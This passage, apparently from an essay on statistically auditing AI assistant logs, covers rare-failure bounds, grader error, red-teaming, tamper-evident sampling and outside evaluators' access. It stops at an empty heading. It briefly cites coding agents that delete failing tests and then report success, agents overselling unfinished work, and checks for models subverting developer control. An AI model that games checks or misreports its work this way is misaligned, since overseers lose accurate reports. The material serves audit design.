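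The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a much better grader. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on failures and good conversations must be right more than 99% of the time to beat human labels alone at a 1% failure rate, even with unlimited model labels. At a 0.1% failure rate, it must be right 99.9% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven models could judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

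### Experts who disagree

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. That is reasonable for a rule as definite as a dose limit printed on a package, but when rules are less definite, experts' verdicts may differ from each other as much as the model's differ from theirs.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies about mental health using a shared rubric. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The study attributes the disagreement to coherent but different clinical philosophies, such as differing views on how directive an assistant should be, so averaging the ratings would hide a real dispute.

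Agreement is sometimes better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two studies used different statistics and rating tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that an auditor has to measure agreement for each rule. Training helps but doesn't remove all disagreement. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had two calibration sessions and still found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety.

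Suppose one expert finds 20 failures in the sample of 3,000 and another finds 45. Their estimates are 0.7% and 1.5%, and a larger sample won't eliminate the difference. The auditor can define a failure in advance as a conversation that at least two of three named experts reject, but should also report each expert's rate. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) took a similar approach with two clinicians, who agreed beforehand that the more experienced one's label would count. The study then recalculated its conclusions with the other's labels. Karasan tried alternative labels for 300 passages, which changed the estimate from 16.5% to 15.7%. The published confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty about the labels.

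### Rules that change mid-audit

Suppose a regulator raises the limit for a common medicine after the pharmacists have read half the sample, and 1% of conversations are failures under the old rule but 0.4% are under the new one. If the pharmacists use the new rule only for the second half, the audit will report about 0.7%, which isn't the failure rate under either rule.

If the grading rule changes partway through an audit, the auditor should finish under the old rule or regrade every conversation under the new one. Pinterest records which version of the policy and prompt produced each label and periodically relabels old samples so that rates remain comparable. Regrading is possible only if the company has kept the sampled conversations, which is one reason to agree before the draw on how long to store them.

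Mozer warns that companies often update language models without notice, so the grader can change even if the rule stays the same. If the old version grades the 3,000 conversations that humans also read and the new version grades the rest, the correction will be based on the old version's errors but applied to the new version's labels. The auditor should use one version for the whole audit or regrade everything with the new version.

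### Failures that the reply doesn't show

A grader can't detect some failures just by reading the text. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) used 15 features visible to users to try to separate the confident right answers of a language model that runs on users' own devices from its confident wrong ones. Their classifier scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A grader of such answers has to look up the facts, because tone and style reveal almost nothing about whether an answer is right.

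A coding agent might report that all tests pass after deleting the tests that failed. Its reasoning and file changes would show the deletion, but its final message wouldn't. If both the model grader and the human experts read only the final message, they will agree that nothing is wrong, and the average difference between their labels will be zero. No correction in this section can detect an error that both graders make. To catch it, the company has to log the agent's reasoning and actions and show them to whoever supplies the reference labels. Even then, the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the model.

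Other failures become clear only later. OpenAI calls recognising such risks a difficult, long-term problem because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. An auditor can include later events in the rule, such as by counting a conversation as a failure if the user reports harm from the advice within 30 days. The auditor then can't issue the certificate for October until the end of November.

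Auditors can also use two-phase sampling to measure harm that users never mention to the assistant, which requires follow-up outside the log. Pharmacists grade 3,000 conversations, and researchers contact a random 300 of the users, with their consent, to ask what happened. The average difference between the pharmacists' verdicts and the actual outcomes is used to correct the estimate for the full sample. Users who decline or don't answer leave the same kind of gap as users who opt out of data collection.

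## Failures too rare for the sample

Even if every label is correct, finding no failures in a sample of 3,000 October conversations is compatible with as many as 9,979 failures in the log. That limit may be acceptable for a rule about tone, but not for advice that could kill someone. A larger sample lowers the limit, but halving it takes about twice as many labels.

### The rule of three

If a share p of a very large log fails, the chance that n random draws are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

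p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for any n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 300 operations of one type without a particular complication, a surgeon can't rule out a complication rate of just under 1%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean draws needed for a certificate. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes per label at $60 an hour, each label costs $10. A model's label would cost $0.50 at the 95% saving that Pinterest reported.

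| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean draws needed | Cost at $10 a label | Cost at $0.50 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 | $300 million | $15 million |

Pharmacists would need about 2,500 working years to read the sample in the last row, which is also larger than October's entire log. In a log of 10 million conversations, a failure rate below 1 in 10 million means no failures at all, and the auditor would have to read 95% of the log to certify that.

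A sample of 3/p draws is enough to pass a system only if it contains no failures, and even a good system may still produce one. An assistant whose true failure rate is half the limit p gives a clean sample only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit does so 74% of the time. An auditor who wants to be able to pass a system with one failure in the sample needs about 4.7/p draws.

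The cheaper labels also produce false alarms that people have to check. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations would raise about 300 false alarms in the second row and 30,000 in the third. More seriously, the certificate depends on the share of failures the model catches, which nobody can measure for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

Adding up several rule-of-three bounds can also make the total too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a sample of 3,000 contains none of ten kinds of failure. Adding the ten separate bounds of 0.1% gives a bound of 1% on their combined rate. But because the sample contains none of the ten, the rule can be applied to all of them together, which gives a bound of 0.1%.

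### Once in ten million conversations

Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, in a log much larger than October's. A random sample of a million conversations will contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance of it containing at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or 9.5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor must draw 30 million conversations, the same number as in the table, because the equation is the same.

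OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses an unreleased model to regenerate replies to past conversations. It reports that in the company's experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one example of a behaviour at that rate on average, but 37% of samples that size would contain none. At a billion messages a day, the behaviour would occur 5,000 times daily.

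Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more data than measuring a known one, because a single odd reply may not look like part of a pattern. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed their search would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, with a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds more common than 2.9 in 100,000, which would appear 20 times on average. For a single rule fixed in advance, 700,000 clean draws would give a bound of 0.43 in 100,000.

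### Rate, volume and severity

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how many conversations there are and how much harm each failure does. If V is the number of conversations, rₖ the rate of failures of kind k, and sₖ the average harm from one of them, the expected harm is

V × Σ rₖsₖ.

As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries will produce about one a day if it receives a million queries a day.

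Suppose two assistants each handle 10 million conversations a month, and each recommends too high a dose in 1 of every 100,000, or 100 conversations a month. The first assistant's errors involve vitamin C and cost an average of $20 each for an upset stomach. The second assistant's errors involve a blood thinner, and one in ten leads to hospital treatment costing $20,000. The expected harm is $2,000 a month for the first assistant and $200,000 for the second, although both fail equally often.

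Real failure rates can be just as uninformative about harm. In ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the model asked for needless confirmation in 17.6 of every 100,000 replies and complied with requests related to violent harm in 15.9. An audit that added the two rates would report 33.5 failures per 100,000, and a company could halve that number by fixing only the needless requests for confirmation.

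Most of the uncertainty about total harm also comes from severe failures. Suppose October's sample of 3,000 contains 30 vitamin C mistakes and no blood thinner mistakes. The log then contains an estimated 100,000 vitamin C mistakes, costing $2 million. But it could also contain up to 9,979 blood thinner mistakes, at an average of $2,000 each, which would add about $20 million and make up most of the upper limit on harm.

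If a regulator would tolerate less than one expected failure in a deployment of V conversations, the failure rate must be below 1/V. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3V sampled conversations with no failures to show this, which is three times as many as the deployment contains.

### A million years of flight tests

Software engineers reached the same conclusion about aircraft decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A test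 with no failures would have to run three times as long to satisfy the rule of three.

They also examined a shortcut that resembles how companies patch AI systems. Engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and each fix cut it by a factor of about four. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the later bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

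In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) drew a similar conclusion about software in the most critical roles. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli made one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. They added that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Chat assistants fit this exception, because many copies run at once and the log already records what they did. In three days, a service with a billion conversations a day would record the 3 billion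 needed to certify a one-in-a-billion rate, but labelling them at 50 cents each would cost $1.5 billion.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can't show that avionics software fails rarely enough, but questions whether the software itself must be that reliable. Expected harm depends on the harm per failure as well as the failure rate. If a pharmacist checks every dose before a patient takes it, the assistant fails as often as before, but the harm per failure falls. An auditor needs far fewer than 30 million labels to measure how many errors the pharmacist catches.

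### Weighting and pooling

Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily helps only if something in the log predicts the failure. Suppose October's log of 10 million conversations contains 100 failures, and a classifier flags 100,000 conversations that include 90 of them. A uniform sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of containing any failure. If the auditor draws all 3,000 from the flagged group, the chance is 93%. But if the flags are unrelated to the failures, the flagged group will contain one failure on average, and the chance falls to about 3%.

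Even with the good classifier, the auditor couldn't certify a rate of 1 in 100,000, because the unflagged conversations could still contain thousands of failures. Williams and colleagues suggest weighted sampling for rare failures, but note that it would miss failures that past conversations didn't trigger.

Pooling several months also provides more draws. Twelve clean monthly samples of 3,000 make 36,000 draws, which lowers the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12,000. If the months have equal traffic, this bound is valid for the year's log. It applies to December alone only if the failure rate was stable. If a new version in December fails in 1 of 2,000 conversations and earlier versions never failed, the pooled sample will still be clean 22% of the time. The auditor's certificate for the year will then be correct, because the annual rate is 1 in 24,000, but December's rate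 will be six times the certified limit.

Rates of rare failures can change severalfold between model versions. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of replies that supported extremism was 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lowest rate must rest on very few cases, but these figures don't justify treating the four models as one.

### Extrapolating from milder cases

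In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a test didn't produce. For each prompt, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly generated reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a 1% chance will usually look safe if the tester generates only one reply, but it is more dangerous than a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance.

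The method ranks the prompts by this probability p and converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Under a common model of extreme values, the *Gumbel tail*, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the straight-line trend holds, it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about one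 time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information that another model had written. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of tail model. In forecasts of how common high-risk prompts would be, the typical error was a factor of six or seven with the Gumbel tail, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 with a log-normal distribution fitted to all the prompts.

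The forecast also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. An auditor can ensure this for forecasts about the rest of a log by drawing the test prompts from it at random, but random sampling doesn't show that the tail model is correct. The researchers checked the method only up to a thousandfold extrapolation. A smooth curve is also unlikely to capture a failure with a separate cause. For example, if the assistant misreads micrograms as milligrams only in one unusual file format, its answers to ordinary dose questions will show no sign of the problem.

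Estimating small elicitation probabilities takes many replies per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by a factor of 10 to 20 with *importance sampling*, which uses the same idea as weighting conversations by their chance of selection. They generate replies with an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The method requires access to the model's weights. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a prompt's probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the probability for others.

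### Errors that follow a system's choices

An error that is rare in a uniform sample can be common in use if the system tends to choose the cases where it is wrong. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies this in the design of materials and machine-learning systems, where a *surrogate* model predicts each candidate's quality and researchers pick the one with the highest prediction. If the surrogate badly overrates a share p of candidates, the chance of picking an overrated one from a pool of N can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about Np when Np is small.

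The same could happen in an assistant that writes 100 drafts and sends the one that a scoring model scores highest. Suppose 1 draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, and the scoring model gives those drafts the highest scores because they sound decisive. An auditor who samples drafts at random will find a failure rate of 0.1%. Users will receive a dangerous reply whenever at least one of the 100 drafts is dangerous, which is 9.5% of the time.

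Ma and Zhao found an extreme case in practice with two surrogates they had trained by the same recipe to choose settings for a classifier. In a uniform audit, one overrated 24.7% of candidates and the other 25.2%. When each picked the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did. Uniform audits can therefore overstate the risk as well as understate it.

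The proposed remedy is to let the system choose and then check its choices. By the rule of three, about 300 checks that find no failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the system picks from pools of 100 candidates and the auditor checks random candidates instead of the picks, the same guarantee requires showing that at most 1 in 10,000 candidates is overrated, which takes about 30,000 checks without a failure. A random sample of delivered replies avoids this problem because those replies are the system's choices, but a sample of drafts, or of the options an agent considered before acting, still has it.

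### What adversarial testing adds

In adversarial testing, or *red-teaming*, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. In an afternoon, they can find a failure that a random sample of a million conversations would probably miss, and find it before it harms any user. OpenAI still considers such testing necessary for rare, severe risks.

Like any targeted search, red-teaming gives no failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised prompt may be so strange that it would never occur in use, and that a search that explores the wrong kinds of input can miss failures that do occur.

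Scores on fixed sets of difficult prompts have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues report results for four GPT-5 models on prompts that had previously made OpenAI's models misbehave. None failed on the extremism prompts, yet all four produced extremism-related failures in real traffic. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but the rate in traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

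An auditor can still estimate the rate of a failure that red-teamers discover. If red-teamers find that the assistant misreads micrograms in one file format, the auditor can search the log for that format, make those conversations a separate stratum, and read a random sample of them to estimate how often the failure occurs. Weighted sampling needs an observable feature, which in this case is the file format the red-teamers identified.

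## Who draws the sample, and how an outsider can check it

Every bound so far holds only if someone drew the sample as described. Whoever ran the random number generator knows whether that happened, but everyone else has to trust them or find a way to check. OpenAI's researchers, for example, report that they sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly. Because the company held the log and drew the sample, a regulator can't confirm this from the report alone.

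### What a developer with the log and the dice could do

Suppose October's 10 million conversations include 20,000 dangerous dose recommendations, or 2 in 1,000, and the developer wants a certificate that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A properly random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain none of them only about once in 400 tries.

The developer could delete records. If its safety software has already flagged 15,000 of the failures, deleting them shortens the log by 0.15%, and a random sample of the remaining records has a 22% chance of containing no failures. An auditor who doesn't know how long the log should be won't notice the deletion.

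The developer could also draw several samples and report only the best one. Suppose the log contains exactly 10,000 failures, so the claim is just barely false. A single sample has a 5% chance of containing no failures and producing a false certificate. With five samples, the chance that at least one contains no failures is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Choosing the best sample also lowers the estimated failure rate. A single sample contains three failures on average, but the best of five contains about 1.2, so the developer would typically report 0.04% instead of 0.1%. Common failures are harder to hide this way. At a true rate of 1%, the best of five samples still averages about 24 failures, compared with 30 for a single sample.

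A developer can still rig the sample if it publishes the random numbers. A computer generates them from a starting number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sample. Outsiders who know the seed can repeat the draw, but they can't tell how the developer chose the seed. A developer that knows where the 20,000 failures are could try seeds until one produces a sample that avoids them all. A computer can do this in seconds, since it takes about 400 tries on average.

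Finally, the developer could choose the period after seeing the results. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 every month and the developer audits all twelve months, there is a 46% chance that at least one sample is clean and yields a false certificate. Or the developer might notice that a faulty update ran from 10 to 14 October and start the audit period on the 15th. That certificate could be correct for its period and still mislead anyone who didn't know why the period started then.

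### A draw that anyone can repeat

A few steps, taken in the right order, prevent most of this.

1. Before October begins, the developer and the auditor publish the period, the unit, the failure rule, the sample size and the program that will turn a seed into record numbers.
2. When October ends, the developer numbers the conversations and publishes the count, 10,000,000, with a *commitment* to the whole numbered list.
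3. Only then do several people who don't work for the developer roll dice in public. The digits form the seed.
4. The program turns the seed and the count into 3,000 record numbers. Anyone can run it and get the same ones.
5. The developer hands those 3,000 records to the auditor, who checks each of them against the commitment.
6. The auditor grades the records, counts any record that the developer can't produce as a failure, and publishes the result whatever it is.

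A commitment is a short code computed from some data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs: *hiding*, which means the code reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, which means nobody can feasibly match the same code to different data later. The developer has to publish the commitment before anyone rolls the dice for the seed, because a developer that already knew the seed could number the conversations so that none of the failures were selected.

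Developers can build commitments from a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string that changes unpredictably if even one letter of the file changes. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking companies that fine-tune models for customers, hashes the record of each training step together with a random 256-bit number, or *salt*. If the hash didn't include a salt, someone could guess a short conversation, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes matched.

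The developer can publish a single hash in place of all 10 million. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its root. To prove that a particular conversation was on the list, the developer supplies 24 other hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor combines them with the conversation's own hash and checks whether the result matches the published root. The auditor needs less than a kilobyte of hashes per conversation and doesn't have to see any other conversation.

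Designers of AI record-keeping systems already propose such structures. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log of agents' actions in which each record includes a hash of the previous record, and the operator periodically gets a timestamp for a Merkle root. An auditor can then verify the log without trusting the operator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for public funding decisions, so that anyone can detect later deletions or changes.

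A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can follow the same steps every day. In October it would commit to about 323,000 conversations each evening, and a dice roll the next morning would select about 97 of them. Few users would delete a chat overnight, so few records would be missing for innocent reasons.

### What the check catches and what it can't

Suppose the developer destroys 10,000 of the committed records, or 0.1%, before the dice roll. An auditor who samples 3,000 records then has about a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing record, the same as the chance of finding at least one of 10,000 failures. *ReplayAudit* applies the same calculation to training records. The calculation requires that the set of bad records was fixed before someone drew the random numbers, and that the draw was independent of it.

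The check is much less likely to detect small deletions, with a 26% chance if 1,000 records are missing and a 3% chance if 100 are. But because the auditor counts a missing record as a failure, the developer gains nothing by destroying one. After a clean sample, the bound of 9,979 applies to the combined number of failures and missing records.

The procedure can't detect traffic that the developer never logged, or deleted before making the commitment. Those conversations have no number, so no seed can select them. If the developer leaves all 20,000 failures off the list, none of the later steps will expose the omission. The developer could also rewrite bad replies before committing, or halve the failure rate by adding 10 million invented greetings to the log.

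Receipts would make omissions riskier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system for checking that a provider runs the model it advertises. The provider sends a commitment to some of the model's internal calculations with each response, and the auditor queries the service without identifying itself until the response arrives. For the largest open models, the provider would have to keep about 1 kilobyte of data per token.

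A similar arrangement could test whether a log is complete. The auditor would hold 3,000 ordinary-looking conversations with the assistant during October, keep a receipt for each, and later ask the developer to show where each one appears in the committed list. The receipts would let the auditor prove that a conversation was missing. If none were missing, the auditor would have good evidence that the developer rarely drops conversations like these. A developer that drops only failures might still pass, because few of the 3,000 would be failures. The auditor should therefore include some requests known to make the assistant fail.

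### Elections and company accounts

Election officials have used public draws for years. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they pick ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is below a limit set in advance. Close contests need larger samples, as Orange County, CA Elections' *Risk Limiting Audit 2nd Supervisorial District Vacancy Election* explains.

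State officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice for Pennsylvania's audit of its 2022 election for governor and entered the digits into a program that selected batches of ballots, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice*. County auditors then counted those batches by hand. In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice. The county publishes the resulting seed, and observers can enter it and the list of ballots into a public program to reproduce the sample, according to Orange County, CA Elections' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. It is better to have several people roll the dice because a skilled cheat can control how they land.

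These audits also have a list that the voting machines didn't produce. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from an organization that supports elections around the world, defines a *ballot manifest* as a log that audit officials create of where and how the ballots are stored. Officials can compare the number of paper ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. An AI developer's software writes every record in the log, and the developer counts them. Outsiders have no independent count to compare with the developer's total.

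Financial auditors also work from records that the company wrote. Shekhar and colleagues note that the law requires an external auditor to attest with "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. For each sale they sample, auditors can examine the whole sales process, and the customer and the bank have their own records of the payment. If a company invents a sale or leaves one out, its records may not match theirs.

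Some AI traffic is also recorded outside the developer's logs. Businesses that reach a model through an API often log their own calls, and the developer bills them for each one. An auditor could ask a random sample of these customers how many calls they made in October and compare the answers with the developer's count. Consumer chats are harder to check this way because the history a user sees usually comes from the developer's own servers.

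### What European law says about sampling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Its Article 12 requires auditors to choose the sample's size and method with a view to "minimising the detection risk and without interference by the audited provider". Detection risk is the risk of missing a misstatement that matters to the audit's conclusion.

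The choice of sample must also ensure "representativeness of the data or information". Auditors must consider, as appropriate, the whole audited period, changes to the service and its context, algorithmic personalization, and groups such as minors. They must justify the sample size and sampling method in their report. An explanatory recital suggests that auditors sample from the different groups that personalization creates, or state the margin of error and why it is acceptable. Neither the article nor the recital requires a random draw, a confidence level or a commitment to the records.

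Other articles deal with some of the manipulations described earlier. Under Article 3(2), each audit period starts as soon as the previous one ends, so a platform can't skip a bad month. Article 5(2) gives auditors access to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data. Under Article 2(7), an omission from the data a platform supplies counts as a misstatement even if it was unintentional. The platform still selects and hires its auditor.

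In practice the samples have been small. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the first risk assessments and audit reports under the Act. The accounting firm EY described its sampling in the most consistent detail. It typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, checking whether each had a required attribute, such as being correct. KPMG mostly sampled at random and took more items where the risk was higher, but described its methods in less detail. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical methods without saying when it used each.

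If 25 randomly chosen items all pass, the exact 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 11%. When EY found an exception, it tested at least 15 more items, for a total of at least 40. One fault in 40 gives the same 11% bound, but allowing this second round raises the risk of passing a population with an 11% fault rate from 5% to almost 8%. Samples of this size can show that a procedure often goes wrong, but they are too small to support a claim like "fewer than 1 in 1,000 items are faulty".

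Some platforms measure rule-breaking content more carefully. Sekwenz and colleagues single out Snapchat, which estimates how common such content is from daily random samples and reports the margin of error.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers carry out this *post-market monitoring* themselves, and the article sets no rules for sampling.

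### The access that outside groups have now

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups would work inside the company: the safety evaluators Apollo Research and METR, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the groups may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't estimate failure rates in ChatGPT's user traffic.

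METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its access includes sampling the model's recorded attempts at tasks. To estimate the rate of misbehaviour across the whole run, METR would need a complete list of those attempts and would have to draw its own random sample from it. Apollo's assessment will cover the claim that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. Apollo's first-stage access includes behaviours that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. A single flagged case could refute the claim, but to support it, Apollo would also need a random sample of the traffic that the monitors didn't flag.

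OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the groups see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have six weeks of access and can request more, subject to OpenAI's approval. OpenAI must also approve the staff and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment, will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Much like counting missing records, these disclosure rights at least let readers see where the gaps are.

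Critics wanted more access because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

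### A public dataset that nobody drew at random

Outsiders can avoid negotiating access by using public records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, examined about 8,600 sessions of people using AI coding agents. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A model graded each session for *overselling*, such as declaring a task finished when it wasn't. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions.

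Neither figure estimates how often coding agents oversell in general. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected sessions only from public code repositories whose developers chose to publish their agent logs through a tool from Entire.io, so work on private code, such as a bank's, could not be selected. It also warns that these early adopters may not resemble other users. Transluce's sessions come from a single organization. Combining the two collections doesn't help, because the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1.8% depending on how many sessions came from each. Zhang also warns against comparing models, since each one ran on a different, non-random part of the data.

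A few projects can dominate such a collection. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) filtered a version of SWE-chat down to 716 sessions and found that a random 100 of them would include about 31 from one repository, that of Entire.io's own tool. A random sample from that pool would therefore give a lot of weight to how agents behave on one company's code.

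Still, other researchers can download the SWE-chat sessions and grade them again, which they can't do with OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic. To produce a representative rate that outsiders can check, the maker of a coding agent would have to commit to its full log and let someone else draw the random sample.

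## From last month's log to next month's traffic

An audit covers only past conversations, even if the log is complete and anyone can repeat the random draw. Many people who ask for an audit want to know what the assistant will do next. For example, a hospital deciding whether to offer the assistant to its patients from November needs to know how it will behave with them, but the audit can only show how it behaved in October.

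### Buying ore and choosing wheat

Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, divided statistical studies by what people will do with the results. In an *enumerative* study, they act on the material that the statistician sampled, as when a buyer samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for that shipload. In an *analytic* study, they act on the process that produced the material, to improve future results. Trials of wheat varieties and drugs are analytic, because farmers and doctors will apply the results to other fields and patients.

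Deming distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones by asking whether a complete count would answer the question. Assaying all the ore would settle its price, but giving a new drug to every patient in a hospital and recording the results would not settle whether next year's patients should get it.

An audit of October's log is enumerative if a regulator uses it to fine the company for each bad reply that month, and analytic if the hospital uses it to make its decision. Both can use the same 3,000 labels, but the 95% confidence level applies only to the number of bad replies in October. In an enumerative study, such as sampling ore before buying it, the buyer can decide that overpaying by $500 is tolerable and take enough samples to make a larger mistake unlikely. Deming thought that nobody could calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because no amount of data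 shows what conditions will be like later.

Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, argued that a complete count of last month's factory output is only a larger sample of what the same machines might produce. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, made the same argument about a national census, which is a complete inventory but only a sample when used as a basis for action. Both papers treat the data as one result of a process, as superpopulation models do.

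Deming wrote in 1941 that if factory measurements behave like numbered chips drawn from a well-stirred bowl, a statistician can make valid predictions about the next hundred or thousand measurements. To judge whether they do, he used a criterion from the quality-control pioneer Walter Shewhart that requires at least 100 readings. An auditor could apply the same idea to 100 daily failure rates. But a stable record supports a prediction only while the process that produced it stays the same, and a developer can change that process overnight by updating the model.

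In 1975 Deming wrote that there is "no statistical method by which to extrapolate" beyond the conditions of a test, and that only knowledge of the subject can justify going further. He gave the example of a railway that carried iron ore. Two years of tests showed that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the average weight per car. The railway could use this result because its engineers and accountants were confident that the pattern would continue, although they could not infer this from statistical theory.

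### A month without failures

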